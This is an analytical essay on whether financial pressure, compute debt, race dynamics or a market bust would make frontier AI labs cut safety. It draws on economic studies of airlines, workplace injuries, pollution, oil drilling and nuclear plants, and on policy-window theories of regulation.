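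Companies that stand to gain from taking more risk may be rare. In *Are Bank Shareholders Enemies of Regulators or a Potential Source of Market Discipline?*, Park and Peristiani estimated each bank's chance of failing within a year and compared it with the bank's stock market value. Riskier banks were worth less to shareholders until the chance of failure reached about 17% a year. Above that level, more risk made them worth more. Only about 3% of bank holding companies were above it, even though the study covered 1986 to 1992, a terrible time for American banks. The study measured what shareholders rewarded, and managers may not have acted on it. It also considered only the risk that a bank would fail, whereas an AI model could do a great deal of damage without threatening the lab that made it.

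By this standard, the large labs have plenty to protect. OpenAI is still burning cash, so most of its trillion-dollar valuation must reflect profit that investors expect later. But the valuation rests on the same optimism as the compute contracts. In a bust, expected profits would shrink while the compute bills stayed the same, so the labs would lose this reason to be careful when they most needed it.

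### Customers who pay for safety

Take-or-pay contracts make both accidents and delays more expensive. In the earlier example, the contract raised the cost of a month's delay from $1 billion to $3 billion. But the lab would also have to keep paying for its compute if customers left after an accident. Suppose a month of testing would remove a 10% risk of an accident that drove customers away for a year. The lab should run the test with or without the contract, because it would give up $1 billion to avoid an average loss of $1.2 billion without it, or $3 billion to avoid an average loss of $3.6 billion with it.

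If a lab can pay its bills and lost sales are the only cost of an accident, the contract doesn't affect its decision about whether to release. The contract favors release when the main cost is something else, such as damages, because it makes delay more expensive and leaves the damages unchanged.

How much customers care about safety depends on which accidents hurt them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The supplier decides how much to spend on safety training and then bargains with each agency over the price. The agencies can add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

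Each agency's cost per sale is *a* + *b*/*N*<sup>β</sup>, where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* reflects how expensive accidents are, and *N* is the amount of useful safety data behind the agency's chatbot. The exponent *β* is positive, so more data reduces accidents, but each additional batch helps less. In the main version of the model, only the agencies pay for accidents, but the supplier still invests in safety because it can charge more for a safer product.

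Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because an agency with lower costs can take sales from the others. The supplier, however, may spend too little. Suppose an improvement costs the supplier 6 and saves ten agencies 1 each. If bargaining gives the supplier half the savings, it receives only 5 and doesn't make the improvement, even though the agencies would be better off paying the full 6.

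In Tsoy's model, the supplier also invests more when customers pay a flat subscription on top of running costs than when the whole fee depends on use. Most of Anthropic's business customers pay by use, the arrangement that leads to less investment in the model.

Tsoy's model has no rival suppliers, and Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks. The second omission makes the result less reassuring. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that doesn't mislead its customers, but it gains almost nothing if the same chatbot refuses to help a stranger build a weapon. Customer demand therefore gives labs a good reason to work on reliability, but little reason to delay a profitable AI system over a small chance of disaster.

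### Insurers and lenders

Insurers could in principle fill this gap, because they pay when strangers sue the companies they cover. According to Trout, they can charge riskier companies more, inspect them, refuse to cover them, or make cover conditional on particular safety practices. They can also pay for safety research. But an insured company has less reason to take care, because the insurer will pay for much of the damage. Insurance reduces accidents only if the insurer's efforts more than make up for that.

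Most insurers were doing little about AI risk in 2026. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the risk from AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, is covered by older policies whose prices don't reflect it. In one survey it cites, nearly half of underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, but in another only one in five businesses said they had mature arrangements for governing autonomous agents. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies, which protects them but removes their reason to check how anyone manages AI risk. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could produce claims worldwide at once. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues expect the worst risks to need purpose-built institutions.

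Lenders have a different reason to want caution. They gain nothing from a lab's success beyond repayment, so in the release example, lenders owed 50 would prefer the lab to wait even if a successful release would make the lab worth 600. They could require certain tests as a condition of the loan, though Myers's doubts about enforcing such terms apply to these too. But lenders would have no financial reason to object to a release that endangered millions of people if the lab could still repay them.

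### Rivalry without debt

People who blame rivalry between labs can accept most of this and still think invested capital matters little. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, grants that safety may be profitable if customers or regulators demand it, but he expects competition for market share to distort labs' decisions. He notes that OpenAI itself warns in its charter of a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". He wants governments to clarify antitrust law so that labs can test each other's models, share accident reports and agree to pause together, none of which depends on how much the labs owe.

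A small change to the release example produces the same behavior without debt. If a rival would release first and take 5 of the lab's value, waiting would be worth 55 to the owners instead of 60, so they would release for an average of 58.5. They would do the same if the rival took any amount above 1.5.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

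A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, a team that lowers its safety level *s* by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by *ε* if the team wins. Each of the *n* teams wins equally often, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or stay at full safety if that exceeds 1.

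With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If *e* falls to 0.5, the risk disappears with two teams and falls to 60% with five. These figures illustrate the model and are not forecasts.

Information can increase the chance of disaster. For two teams with *μ* and *e* equal to 1, the chance rises from 50% to 67% when each team learns its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks. The chance is also 67% when both teams know each other's capabilities. In that case, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader. Public test scores probably put AI labs closer to knowing each other's capabilities than to complete ignorance.

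The teams in the model take terrible risks even though none of them borrows and none can use limited liability to escape the consequences of a disaster. This is the strongest theoretical reason to doubt that paying off the labs' debts would make them safe.

Money could still matter indirectly. If a lab's debts meant that a rival's success would bankrupt it, *e* would be higher. With two teams and *μ* = 1, raising *e* from 0.6 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from 17% to 50% in the version without information. High costs could also reduce the danger by keeping new teams out. And if some labs had far more compute than others, differences in capability might matter more than shortcuts on safety, which would mean a higher *μ* and a safer race. The model does not determine which effect would be largest.

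Wealthy companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft have joined the competition. Their spending on data centers is evidence of a race to build capacity, which need not involve neglecting safety. A government that feared losing a military advantage would also have a reason to hurry, even if its AI program had no shareholders or debts.

### Where the predictions differ

If debt is the main reason labs break safety commitments, a lab should become more careful after raising a large sum from shareholders, and it should be most tempted to break its commitments when debt payments are due. If rivalry is the main reason, raising money should make little difference, and the temptation should be greatest when a competitor is about to release something better. Rich companies should then break safety commitments about as often as heavily indebted ones facing the same competition.

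The debt account and the race model also disagree about the effects of a bust. In the debt account, the surviving labs would become more dangerous if they were short of money. In the race model, having fewer competitors usually reduces the danger, although it can increase it when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters much more than shortcuts. Requiring every lab to run the same tests would help a great deal if rivalry were the problem, because no lab would fall behind by complying. It would help less if a lab urgently needed revenue, because that lab would still have a reason to evade the rule.

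In practice, the effects of competition and of financial obligations for compute are hard to separate, because the labs took on those obligations to compete. A lab that breaks a safety commitment in 2026 is likely to have both a strong competitor and an enormous compute bill. The clearest evidence would come from comparing companies that face similar competition but owe very different amounts.

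## Two views of what a bust would do to regulation

A bust would change the behavior of governments as well as labs. Some people who want strict rules for AI think it would be their best chance to get them, because the companies would be weak and the public angry. Others expect it to set AI safety back by years, because politicians would decide that both the technology's promise and its dangers had been exaggerated.

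### A weakened industry and an angry public

*We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, makes the hopeful case most directly. It argues that after a crash, labs would struggle to fight off campaigns to restrict them because they would be short of money and their executives would be distracted. Journalists would turn on companies they once admired, and the public would be furious about the wasted money. Lobbying would weaken too, though the hyperscalers could still fund it from their older businesses.

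According to the post, this opportunity is better than a "warning shot", an AI accident frightening enough to make governments act. A model that could cause such an accident would already be powerful, and the industry could use that power to win support for supposedly safer versions. Governments might not respond sensibly anyway.

Political scientists call a chance like this a policy window. The idea comes from a 1984 book by John Kingdon. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain that the book divides policymaking into three streams: problems, proposals and politics. The politics stream includes elections, lobbying and the public mood, and Brookings' *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (2026) notes that even a newly appointed judge can change it. Major reform becomes possible when the three streams meet, which happens rarely and briefly, and most windows close unused. Cairney and Zahariadis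 (2016) add that attention often moves to another problem before anyone can design a solution, so proposals may need to be ready beforehand.

*After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) argues that Congress should debate its response to a crash before one forces it to improvise. It proposes restricting deals in which suppliers invest in their own customers, turning abandoned data centers into a public cloud, separating the business of making models from that of owning data centers, and creating a new digital regulator. Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group, said in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, that many of the boldest ideas for reforming banks came about five years after the 2008 crisis, too late to matter.

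None of Ramzanali's eight headline proposals is about testing models for dangerous capabilities. He mentions AI-assisted terrorism as a separate crisis that needs its own planning. This is reasonable in a paper about a financial crash, but it suggests a difficulty for the hopeful view. A crash would draw attention to lost savings and jobs, so safety advocates would have to connect their proposals to those problems. For example, they might ask Congress to give the new regulator power over testing as well as finance.

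### Perez's theory of crashes and reform

Carlota Perez, who studies the history of technology, offers a broader version of the hopeful view in *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages* (2012). She describes five technological revolutions since 1771. Each begins with an installation period of two or three decades, in which investors put large sums into new technology and infrastructure while governments mostly don't intervene. Inequality grows and a financial bubble forms. The crash and recession that follow are a turning point, when public pressure can push governments to take an active role again. If they do, the benefits spread more widely during a deployment period of another two or three decades.

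| Technology and starting date | Boom | Recession | Broader prosperity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories and canals, 1771 | Canal mania | 1793–97 | Early 19th-century growth in Britain |
| Steam and railways, 1829 | Railway mania | 1848–50 | Victorian boom |
| Steel and heavy engineering, 1875 | Infrastructure abroad, funded from London | 1890–95 | Belle Époque in Europe, Progressive Era in the US |
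| Oil, cars and mass production, 1908 | Roaring Twenties | 1929–33 in Europe, 1929–43 in the US | Postwar boom |
| Computing and telecommunications, 1971 | Dot-com and later financial booms | From 2007 | Still to come, in Perez's view |

Perez regards AI as the latest part of the computing revolution. "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash," she said in The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025). But she doesn't think a crash guarantees reform. A crash exposes fraud and unfairness, which angers most people, while those who profited from the boom defend the existing order. She suggests that resistance to the New Deal helped prolong the American slump of the 1930s, and that it took the Second World War to overcome that resistance. She also told Lebdioui (2025), in *A Conversation with Carlota Perez*, that governments met the crashes of 2000 and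 2008 with "free money to continue the casino" and not the reforms she wanted.

Perez's reforms also wouldn't necessarily make AI safer. She has in mind antitrust agencies, welfare states and investment in skills and infrastructure, which help a technology spread and distribute its benefits. People who want labs to slow down might be alarmed by a golden age of deployment. Perez also accepts that governments can steer a technology toward terrible ends, since mass production served Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union as well as the postwar democracies. The technology newsletter Stratechery applies this point to the years after the dot-com crash, when the American government worked with technology and telecommunications companies on mass surveillance.

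Critics have questioned whether the pattern exists. In an otherwise admiring review of Perez's 2002 book, *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, Roehner (2003) pointed out that five cases can support only a very simple theory, and asked for more data and less narrative. Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, reports no general agreement that economies move in waves of about fifty years. Detecting such a wave requires one or two centuries of annual data with the long-run growth trend removed, and different ways of removing the trend can produce almost any cycle the researcher wants. This problem weakens Perez's argument less than it weakens theories of regular cycles, because hers requires only that events repeat in the same order.

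Dating the turning point is a more serious problem for using the theory to predict what an AI bust would do. Stratechery argued in 2021 that the dot-com crash was the turning point and that the golden age had already happened, whereas Perez was still waiting for it. If a turning point can last for twenty years or more, we can't use the theory to predict whether laws would follow a bust soon enough to affect frontier labs. There may also be no crash. Thompson (2026) thinks AI could be a rare exception to Perez's pattern, because revenue has surged along with spending.

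Reform might happen without a crash. A 2025 essay in the investing publication Colossus uses Perez's theory but puts AI at the end of the computing wave. It observes that the dot-com crash gave governments the popular support to reassert themselves over technology companies. The backlash against AI, however, began during the boom.

### Why the case for safety could suffer

Leicht argues in *Bubble Politics* that a bust could do great harm to AI policy even if it had little effect on AI itself. Investors have bet on futures that can't all happen. For example, some data centers will pay off only if a few countries supply computing to the whole world, and others only if every country insists on having its own. Some of these bets will therefore fail even if AI transforms the economy, and nervous investors and politicians could turn a few failures into a general retreat.

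People who work on AI policy earned their credibility by predicting faster progress than others expected. Leicht thinks that after a bust, politicians would conclude that these people had been wrong. Policies against catastrophic risks would suffer most because support for them depends on the belief that AI will become extremely powerful. Populist attacks on AI would also become more attractive.

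Like the hopeful camp, Leicht therefore expects a bust to increase pressure for some kinds of regulation. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* agrees with Leicht that warnings about powerful AI would persuade few people. It proposes building a broad movement with other groups that have reasons to oppose AI companies, possibly using civil disobedience. Leicht fears that public anger at AI companies would displace careful policy. Both could be right, depending on the rule. A copyright law that made training much more expensive might slow every lab, while a local ban on data centers would not affect models that already exist.

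Leicht advises keeping quiet for a while, since experts who insisted that they had never predicted share prices would only remind politicians of what they had predicted. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, another LessWrong post, also predicts that people will dismiss AI risk as puffery, but recommends that safety researchers speak up. They should criticize companies that misled the public, work with people who study AI's present harms, and explain how chatbots that manipulate users illustrate the larger danger, according to the post. Leicht does see one possible benefit in a small bust. It might separate safety policy from the fortunes of consumer products, which distract from the risks of models that labs use internally.

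Safety research could lose money as well as credibility. Todd (2024), in *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety*, noted that many of the field's donors hold AI investments, including stakes in Anthropic, and might lose half their wealth. He expected new policy to become harder to pass "for some years", although he did not think this would be a rational response to a crash. A 50% fall in AI stocks might push back his forecast for transformative AI by a couple of years, but would barely change his view of how much to spend on safety.

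### Whether a bust would buy time

A delay in AI progress would partly make up for these losses. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* argues that extra time would be the biggest benefit of a bust, because a bust would show that large language models were not leading to human-level AI. But the signs of weakness it relied on, such as low returns for businesses that used AI, look less convincing after Anthropic's rapid growth in 2026. A bust that began with unpaid debts would also provide little evidence about the limits of the technology.

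A bust could still slow AI progress by cutting investment. Todd later agreed with a reader that a large and lasting fall in spending on compute would slow AI a lot. He noted that a stock crash had become more likely to be followed by such a fall because more of the spending relied on debt. But he thought the effects might take a couple of years to appear, because companies would already have paid for much of the growth in compute. Leicht goes further and suggests that the compute needed for human-level AI may already be on order.

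Because of this delay, the window for passing regulation could open before AI progress slows. If public anger peaked in the first year and progress slowed only in the third, legislators would be deciding what to do while models were still improving quickly and when dismissing AI as a fad was most popular.

### Rescues and rivalry with China

Governments might also respond by helping the industry. Ramzanali opposes a bailout and points out that a failing lab, unlike a bank, has no depositors to protect. He worries more about a "slow bailout" through tax breaks and overpriced government contracts. Yet his figures show why politicians would be tempted to help. AI-related investment accounted for more than 90% of American economic growth in the first half of 2025, and he cites an estimate that a bust on the scale of the dot-com crash could destroy over $20 trillion of household wealth. A government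 that had just rescued a lab would be reluctant to impose a rule that might make it fail again. But it could demand something in return for the rescue. Ramzanali suggests public ownership stakes, and a government could also ask for safety tests.

Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) predicts that American labs would seek defense contracts as they lose other income, while cheap Chinese models spread through much of the world. The US government might then tighten controls on chip exports, and international agreement on AI would become even harder. The paper wrongly assumed that models had reached a plateau, but a lab short of money would have reason to seek military work anyway, and the government would then depend, as a customer, on the companies it was supposed to regulate.

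Leicht thinks a bust would make American politicians less willing to support AI, but Chatham House expects them to keep putting innovation ahead of regulation. The difference matters because fear of China can block new rules only if politicians still believe the AI race is worth winning.

### Data centers that can't move

A separate argument concerns bargaining power. In his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*, the economist Raymond Vernon described what became known as the obsolescing bargain. Before a foreign company builds a mine or an oil well, it can go elsewhere, so governments offer it generous terms. Once the company has invested, the government can raise taxes or rewrite the deal, and the company will usually accept it.

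Suppose a data center costs $10 billion to build and will earn $15 billion above its running costs. The company won't build it if a new tax would cost more than $5 billion. Once the center is built, the company could recover perhaps $4 billion by closing it and selling the chips, so it will keep operating unless the tax costs more than $11 billion. In a bust, the center's expected earnings might fall to $6 billion and the resale value of the chips to $1 billion. The company would then close the center if the tax cost more than $5 billion, the same limit as before construction.

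A bust would also help the government. During a boom, a company that dislikes a new rule can threaten to build its next data center somewhere else, but that threat means little when companies aren't building data centers.

The bargain applies less well to AI safety than to taxes. Labs can move their models even though the data centers can't be moved, and they often don't own the data centers they use. To use a data center as leverage over a lab, a government would have to regulate the center itself, for example by forbidding its owner to supply computing to labs that skip required tests.

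A government may also come to depend on the data centers it hosts. Ramzanali told Hendrix that Loudoun County, in Virginia, collects $1.4 billion a year in taxes from them, revenue that would be painful to lose in a recession. Pension funds, retirement accounts and life insurers also supply much of the private credit that helps finance construction, so a rule that made data centers less valuable could hurt ordinary savers. Governments probably depend less on the jobs, at least once construction ends. Missouri exempts a data center from state and local sales taxes if it brings $25 million of investment and just ten jobs.

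### The facts in dispute

Past busts offer evidence on some of these disagreements. The hopeful view requires that they led reasonably quickly to strong laws that did more than protect investors. If legislatures instead mostly addressed the financial abuses that had just cost people money, an AI bust would be more likely to bring disclosure rules for data center debt than limits on dangerous models.

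The effect of a bust on regulation also depends on whether regulators tend to act before accidents or only after them. If safety rules usually follow deaths, a purely financial crash may do little for safety, however angry people are. If rules usually follow accidents in good times and bad, the industry's finances may matter mainly for how hard it resists them.

After a bust, other companies might buy the failed labs' chips and models at low prices and hire their researchers. AI development could then continue with less debt, and a law aimed at the failed labs might not cover the companies that replaced them.

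## Whether firms short of money cut safety

Frontier labs are too few and too new to show whether financial strain makes a lab less careful, but economists have studied the question in older industries. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) describes an ideal test, which would give extra money at random to one of two identical firms and then compare their injuries. Researchers can't do that, so they look for events that changed some companies' finances for reasons unrelated to safety, or follow the same companies through financially good and bad years.

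### Everyday safety when money is tight

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the accident rates of 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their operating margins (profit before interest and taxes, as a share of revenue) in the previous year. Accidents can reduce profits, so a comparison within the same year could mistake an effect of accidents for their cause. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with a 7.4% lower accident rate. For a typical airline of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42, or one fewer accident in every four million flights.

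That estimate falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. But the link became stronger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with its own long-run average. An airline's accident rate rose after its own worse financial years, which makes the link harder to explain by some airlines having bad managers, who might be poor at both safety and making money.

The link between profits and safety came mainly from the smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect among the largest. The difference was sharper in reports of less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986. Each extra percentage point of profit margin went with 4 to 8% fewer incidents at small airlines, while higher profits at the largest went with more reported incidents. This may only mean that the more profitable large airlines reported a larger share of their incidents.

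In 1986, Golbe found no clear link between airlines' finances and their accidents. Rose points out that Golbe and other early researchers had only a few years of data, all from the major domestic airlines before deregulation in 1978. Accidents are so rare that a small sample can easily miss a real effect. When Rose split her own data into ten-year periods, the margin of error doubled and the results became inconclusive, so Golbe's finding is only weak evidence against Rose's.

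A later study is harder to reconcile with Rose's. Brigham Young University announced that its researcher Madsen had examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found them safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% that an airline's profit was above or below its goal, its chance of an accident was 7% lower. Companies may therefore be most tempted to save on safety when a small saving could decide whether they meet their target. If that holds for AI, a lab about to narrowly miss a quarterly forecast could be more of a worry than one in obvious trouble.

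Cohn and Wardlaw matched injury records from about 25,000 American workplaces, covering 2002 to 2009, to the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them. Their main estimates use the 7,918 workplaces that appear more than once, so that each can be compared with itself over time. When a company's debt rose by 22 percentage points as a share of its assets, its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the next year, relative to the average rate. Injuries serious enough to make someone miss a day's work rose by 6.5%. A company's injuries were unrelated to its debt in later years, so the accidents probably weren't causing the borrowing.

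They then looked at three events that changed how much cash companies had:

- A tax holiday in 2004 let companies bring foreign profits home cheaply.
- The credit freeze of 2007 and 2008 hurt companies whose debts happened to fall due at the time.
- Swings in the oil price changed how much money oil companies had for their other businesses.

In each case, more cash was associated with fewer injuries, or less cash with more. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow would change injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%. The top figure looks slightly too high, because their published coefficient for the credit freeze implies about 9%. The tax holiday and the credit freeze changed cash flow by only about 30% of a standard deviation, so injuries in those cases changed by 2 or 3%.

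None of the three tests is very strong alone. The oil test covers only 19 companies, and injuries at the companies hit hardest by the credit freeze were already following a different trend before it. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that any other explanation would have to account for the same result in three unrelated events. I think that argument is reasonable, and I would not dismiss the finding for lack of a perfect experiment. Cohn and Wardlaw also warn against treating the link between debt and injuries, by itself, as strong evidence of cause and effect.

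The injuries also seem to hurt the companies themselves. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a company's market value relative to its assets was 6.1% lower after a year with an unusually high injury rate. If injuries do reduce a company's value, one that neglects safety is more likely putting off a worthwhile expense because other bills are due than making a shrewd bet with its lenders' money. Wardlaw told The Safety Mag that companies short of cash often pay their debts "at the expense of softer claims", whose benefits are hard to value or take years to appear.

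An earlier study by Filer and Golbe (2003) found that companies with more debt had fewer violations of workplace safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw answer that the sample was small and that a company can save money in ways that injure people without breaking a rule. Both results could be right if indebted companies maintain whatever inspectors check and cut back on other safety measures.

Safety can also worsen when business is good. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that when world metal prices rose, American metal mines had substantially more injuries and broke more safety rules. Events that gave the mines more cash without raising the value of their output had the opposite effect.

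Suppose a repair at a mine costs $1,000 and stops production for ten hours. If each hour of production earns $100, the total cost is $2,000. If higher prices raise that to $300 an hour, the total cost is $4,000. A mine with no cash can't pay the initial $1,000. During a boom, the mine has the money, but its managers are reluctant to stop production. In the mines that Charles and colleagues studied, this reluctance generally mattered more than a lack of cash.

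### Harm that falls on other people

An employer bears some of the cost of a worker's injury, but much of the harm from pollution falls on people outside the company. American law can make a company pay to clean up a toxic site even after the site has closed. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court limited when a parent company must pay for an insolvent subsidiary's cleanup. Controlling the subsidiary was not enough to make the parent liable as an operator unless it had directly run the polluting site. Some regional courts already followed a similar rule, so the decision changed the law in only part of the country.

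Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference to study plants belonging to 6,953 parent companies. In the five years after the law changed in some regions, plants there released 5 to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than comparable plants elsewhere. They also made 15 to 17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution. They didn't produce noticeably more goods, which could otherwise have explained the extra waste.

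The increase came mainly from subsidiaries less able to pay their debts, and from parents that were near financial distress or already faced environmental claims. This fits Shavell's argument about companies that can't pay for the harm they do, since a parent gains from the ruling only if its subsidiary runs out of money. But Akey and Appel also suggest that struggling parents may have needed the cash for something more urgent.

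Giving a company more cash should help if it skips precautions because it lacks money, but may not if it skips them because others will pay for the damage. The study can't fully separate these two reasons. It also measures steady pollution rather than sudden accidents, and the event it uses changed companies' legal protection rather than their debts.

### Risks that would hurt the company itself

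Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, found that oil and gas companies took less investment risk as they approached distress. Yet these companies should be good candidates for risk-shifting, or gambling with lenders' money. They can drill exploratory wells in search of new oil instead of development wells in proven fields, and a big discovery can rescue a struggling company within months.

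The detailed figures come from a draft, Gilje (2015), which covers 184 American companies from 1997 to 2010. About 26% of their exploratory wells failed, compared with 4% of their development wells. Exploration averaged 32% of a company's investment, but that share was about 7 percentage points lower when the company's debt was in the top quarter of the sample.

Gilje also used the collapses in energy prices in 1998 and 2008, which hurt some companies more than others because they owned different mixes of oil and gas. He compared companies that had owed similar amounts beforehand. The estimated chance of default rose from 3% to 44% in the harder-hit group and from 4% to 18% in the other. The harder-hit group then cut risky investment by more than the other group did, and the difference was 75% of the average level. This effect is several times larger than the year-to-year comparison suggests,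 so its direction is more believable than its size.

The cuts were concentrated among companies with bank loans, debts due soon and strict covenants (financial conditions attached to a loan). None of the loans limited exploration directly, but a company close to breaking a covenant had good reason to avoid a run of dry wells, because a breach would give the bank power over it.

This is good evidence against the idea that companies in financial trouble will take any gamble. It is weaker evidence about safety, since a dry well costs the company and its lenders money but doesn't injure anybody. Other research on risk-shifting is mixed. Gilje cites a study by Andrade and Kaplan that found no unusually risky investments among 31 distressed firms, and one by Eisdorfer whose results fit the risk-shifting theory.

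Debt may also make companies hurry. Gilje, Loutskina and Murphy (2020), in *Drilling and Debt*, studied 69 oil and gas firms and found that the heavily indebted ones completed projects early, at the expense of long-run returns. They did this most just before renegotiating their debts, apparently because it gave them more valuable collateral to show lenders. A lab that needs to raise money might likewise rush out a model to impress investors, even if it would never choose a riskier research program as a gamble.

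Carelessness can also be expensive for the owner of a nuclear plant. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies, which sold their electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to raise profits. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared these reactors with the ones that utilities kept, before and after the sales, and found that safety improved at the sold reactors while their output rose.

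In a summary of the research, Hausman reports fewer malfunctions that forced unplanned power changes, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and less radiation exposure among workers. The individual estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. Her explanation is that a running reactor is very profitable, so a safety problem that shuts it down is costly. For example, a 1,000-megawatt reactor that earns $30 per megawatt-hour above its running costs would lose $720,000 a day while closed. Regulated utilities could pass their costs on to customers, so they may have had less reason to worry about outages.

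The improvement in safety is doubtful. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered problems with the data and methods in this research. The effect on emergency shutdowns became much smaller, and was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Their results don't show that the sales made reactors more dangerous, however.

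The study also tests the profit motive more than a shortage of money, because running a reactor was so lucrative. Hausman warns that the result might not hold for a plant about to close, because its owner would have no future profits to protect and might skip repairs.

### Why the results differ

| Setting | Who bears much of the harm | Effect on the company's revenue | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
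| Smaller airlines | Passengers and crew | Some travelers may go elsewhere | More accidents after less profitable years |
| Workplaces | Employees | Usually small, unless work stops | More injuries after debt rises |
| Industrial pollution | Neighbors and taxpayers | Usually none | More pollution when parents have legal protection |
| Oil exploration | Owners and lenders | A dry well earns nothing | Less risky investment near distress |
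| Nuclear plants | Owners in a minor fault, the public in a disaster | A shutdown stops it | No clear decline in safety under profit-seeking owners |

Companies seem to have been more careful about risks that would quickly reduce their own income than about harm to other people. Studies of five industries can't prove this, especially when they measure such different things. But it would explain why oil companies short of money drill fewer risky wells, while manufacturers short of money have more worker injuries.

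The amount of debt may matter less than how close a company is to failure. Cohn and Wardlaw cite a 1997 study by Dionne and colleagues, which found some evidence that debt affected airline accidents, but only at airlines that owed more than they owned. The averages in these studies could therefore understate how much a nearly bankrupt company would cut safety.

### Routine work and rare disasters at AI labs

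Some safety work at an AI lab, such as watching for misuse, fixing faults and keeping the company's systems secure, resembles maintenance at an airline or factory. Evidence from airlines and workplaces suggests that this work would suffer if money ran short. The effects in those industries were modest, mostly under 10% for a typical change in finances.

We can infer much less about catastrophes from the same evidence. The workplaces in Cohn and Wardlaw's study had about four injuries a year for every 100 employees, frequent enough to reveal a small change across thousands of sites. Suppose labs release ten frontier models a year, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and budget cuts double that risk. Over ten years, the expected number of disasters would rise from one to two, a difference too small to distinguish confidently from chance.

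Cohn and Wardlaw note that even in ordinary industries, serious accidents are so rare that safety spending is hard to justify to investors. They mention the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers. Investigators partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. BP was very profitable, so people responsible for safety can face tight budgets even at a rich company.

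### Accidents that stop revenue, and delays that do

A lab loses money when its model is unreliable, much as a nuclear plant does during an outage, but if the model helps a criminal, the lab can keep selling it to everyone else. Trout adds that an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage the whole industry's reputation. If such an accident cost five equally large labs $100 billion in total, the lab that caused it might bear only $20 billion.

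Maintenance can also help a reactor run for more of the year, so safety and output often go together. A lab that delays a model's release to test it gives up revenue, so it is more like a mine that has to stop digging to make a repair. The research on mines therefore suggests that booms and busts would threaten different safety commitments.

In a boom, a lab can easily pay its safety researchers, but delaying a release is expensive and computing capacity for tests is scarce. In a bust, capacity is cheaper and the lab may have less business to lose by waiting, but salaries are harder to pay. A lab that needed a release to pay its next bill would struggle both to pay safety researchers and to delay the release.

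### Inspectors and lenders

Rose suggests two reasons why profits had little effect on safety at the largest airlines. Those airlines may have found it easier to raise money, or federal inspectors may have watched them more closely. Frontier labs can also raise a great deal of money in good times. If they no longer could, there would be much less inspection to keep them from cutting safety, because they design many of their own tests.

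Hausman thinks the nuclear result depends heavily on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Without one, an owner could keep running a reactor with a hidden fault and lose nothing until something went wrong. She expects regulators to matter even more for plants near closure. By the same reasoning, outside inspection of AI labs would be most valuable during a bust, when the labs' own reasons for caution would be weakest. Inspectors would have to look beyond published test results, since a struggling lab would probably cut those last.

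Lenders are a weak check on AI labs because most of the labs' payment commitments are for computing capacity, and a supplier's right to payment doesn't by itself give it a bank's influence over how a lab is run. The banks in Gilje's study, by contrast, had made loans with strict financial conditions.

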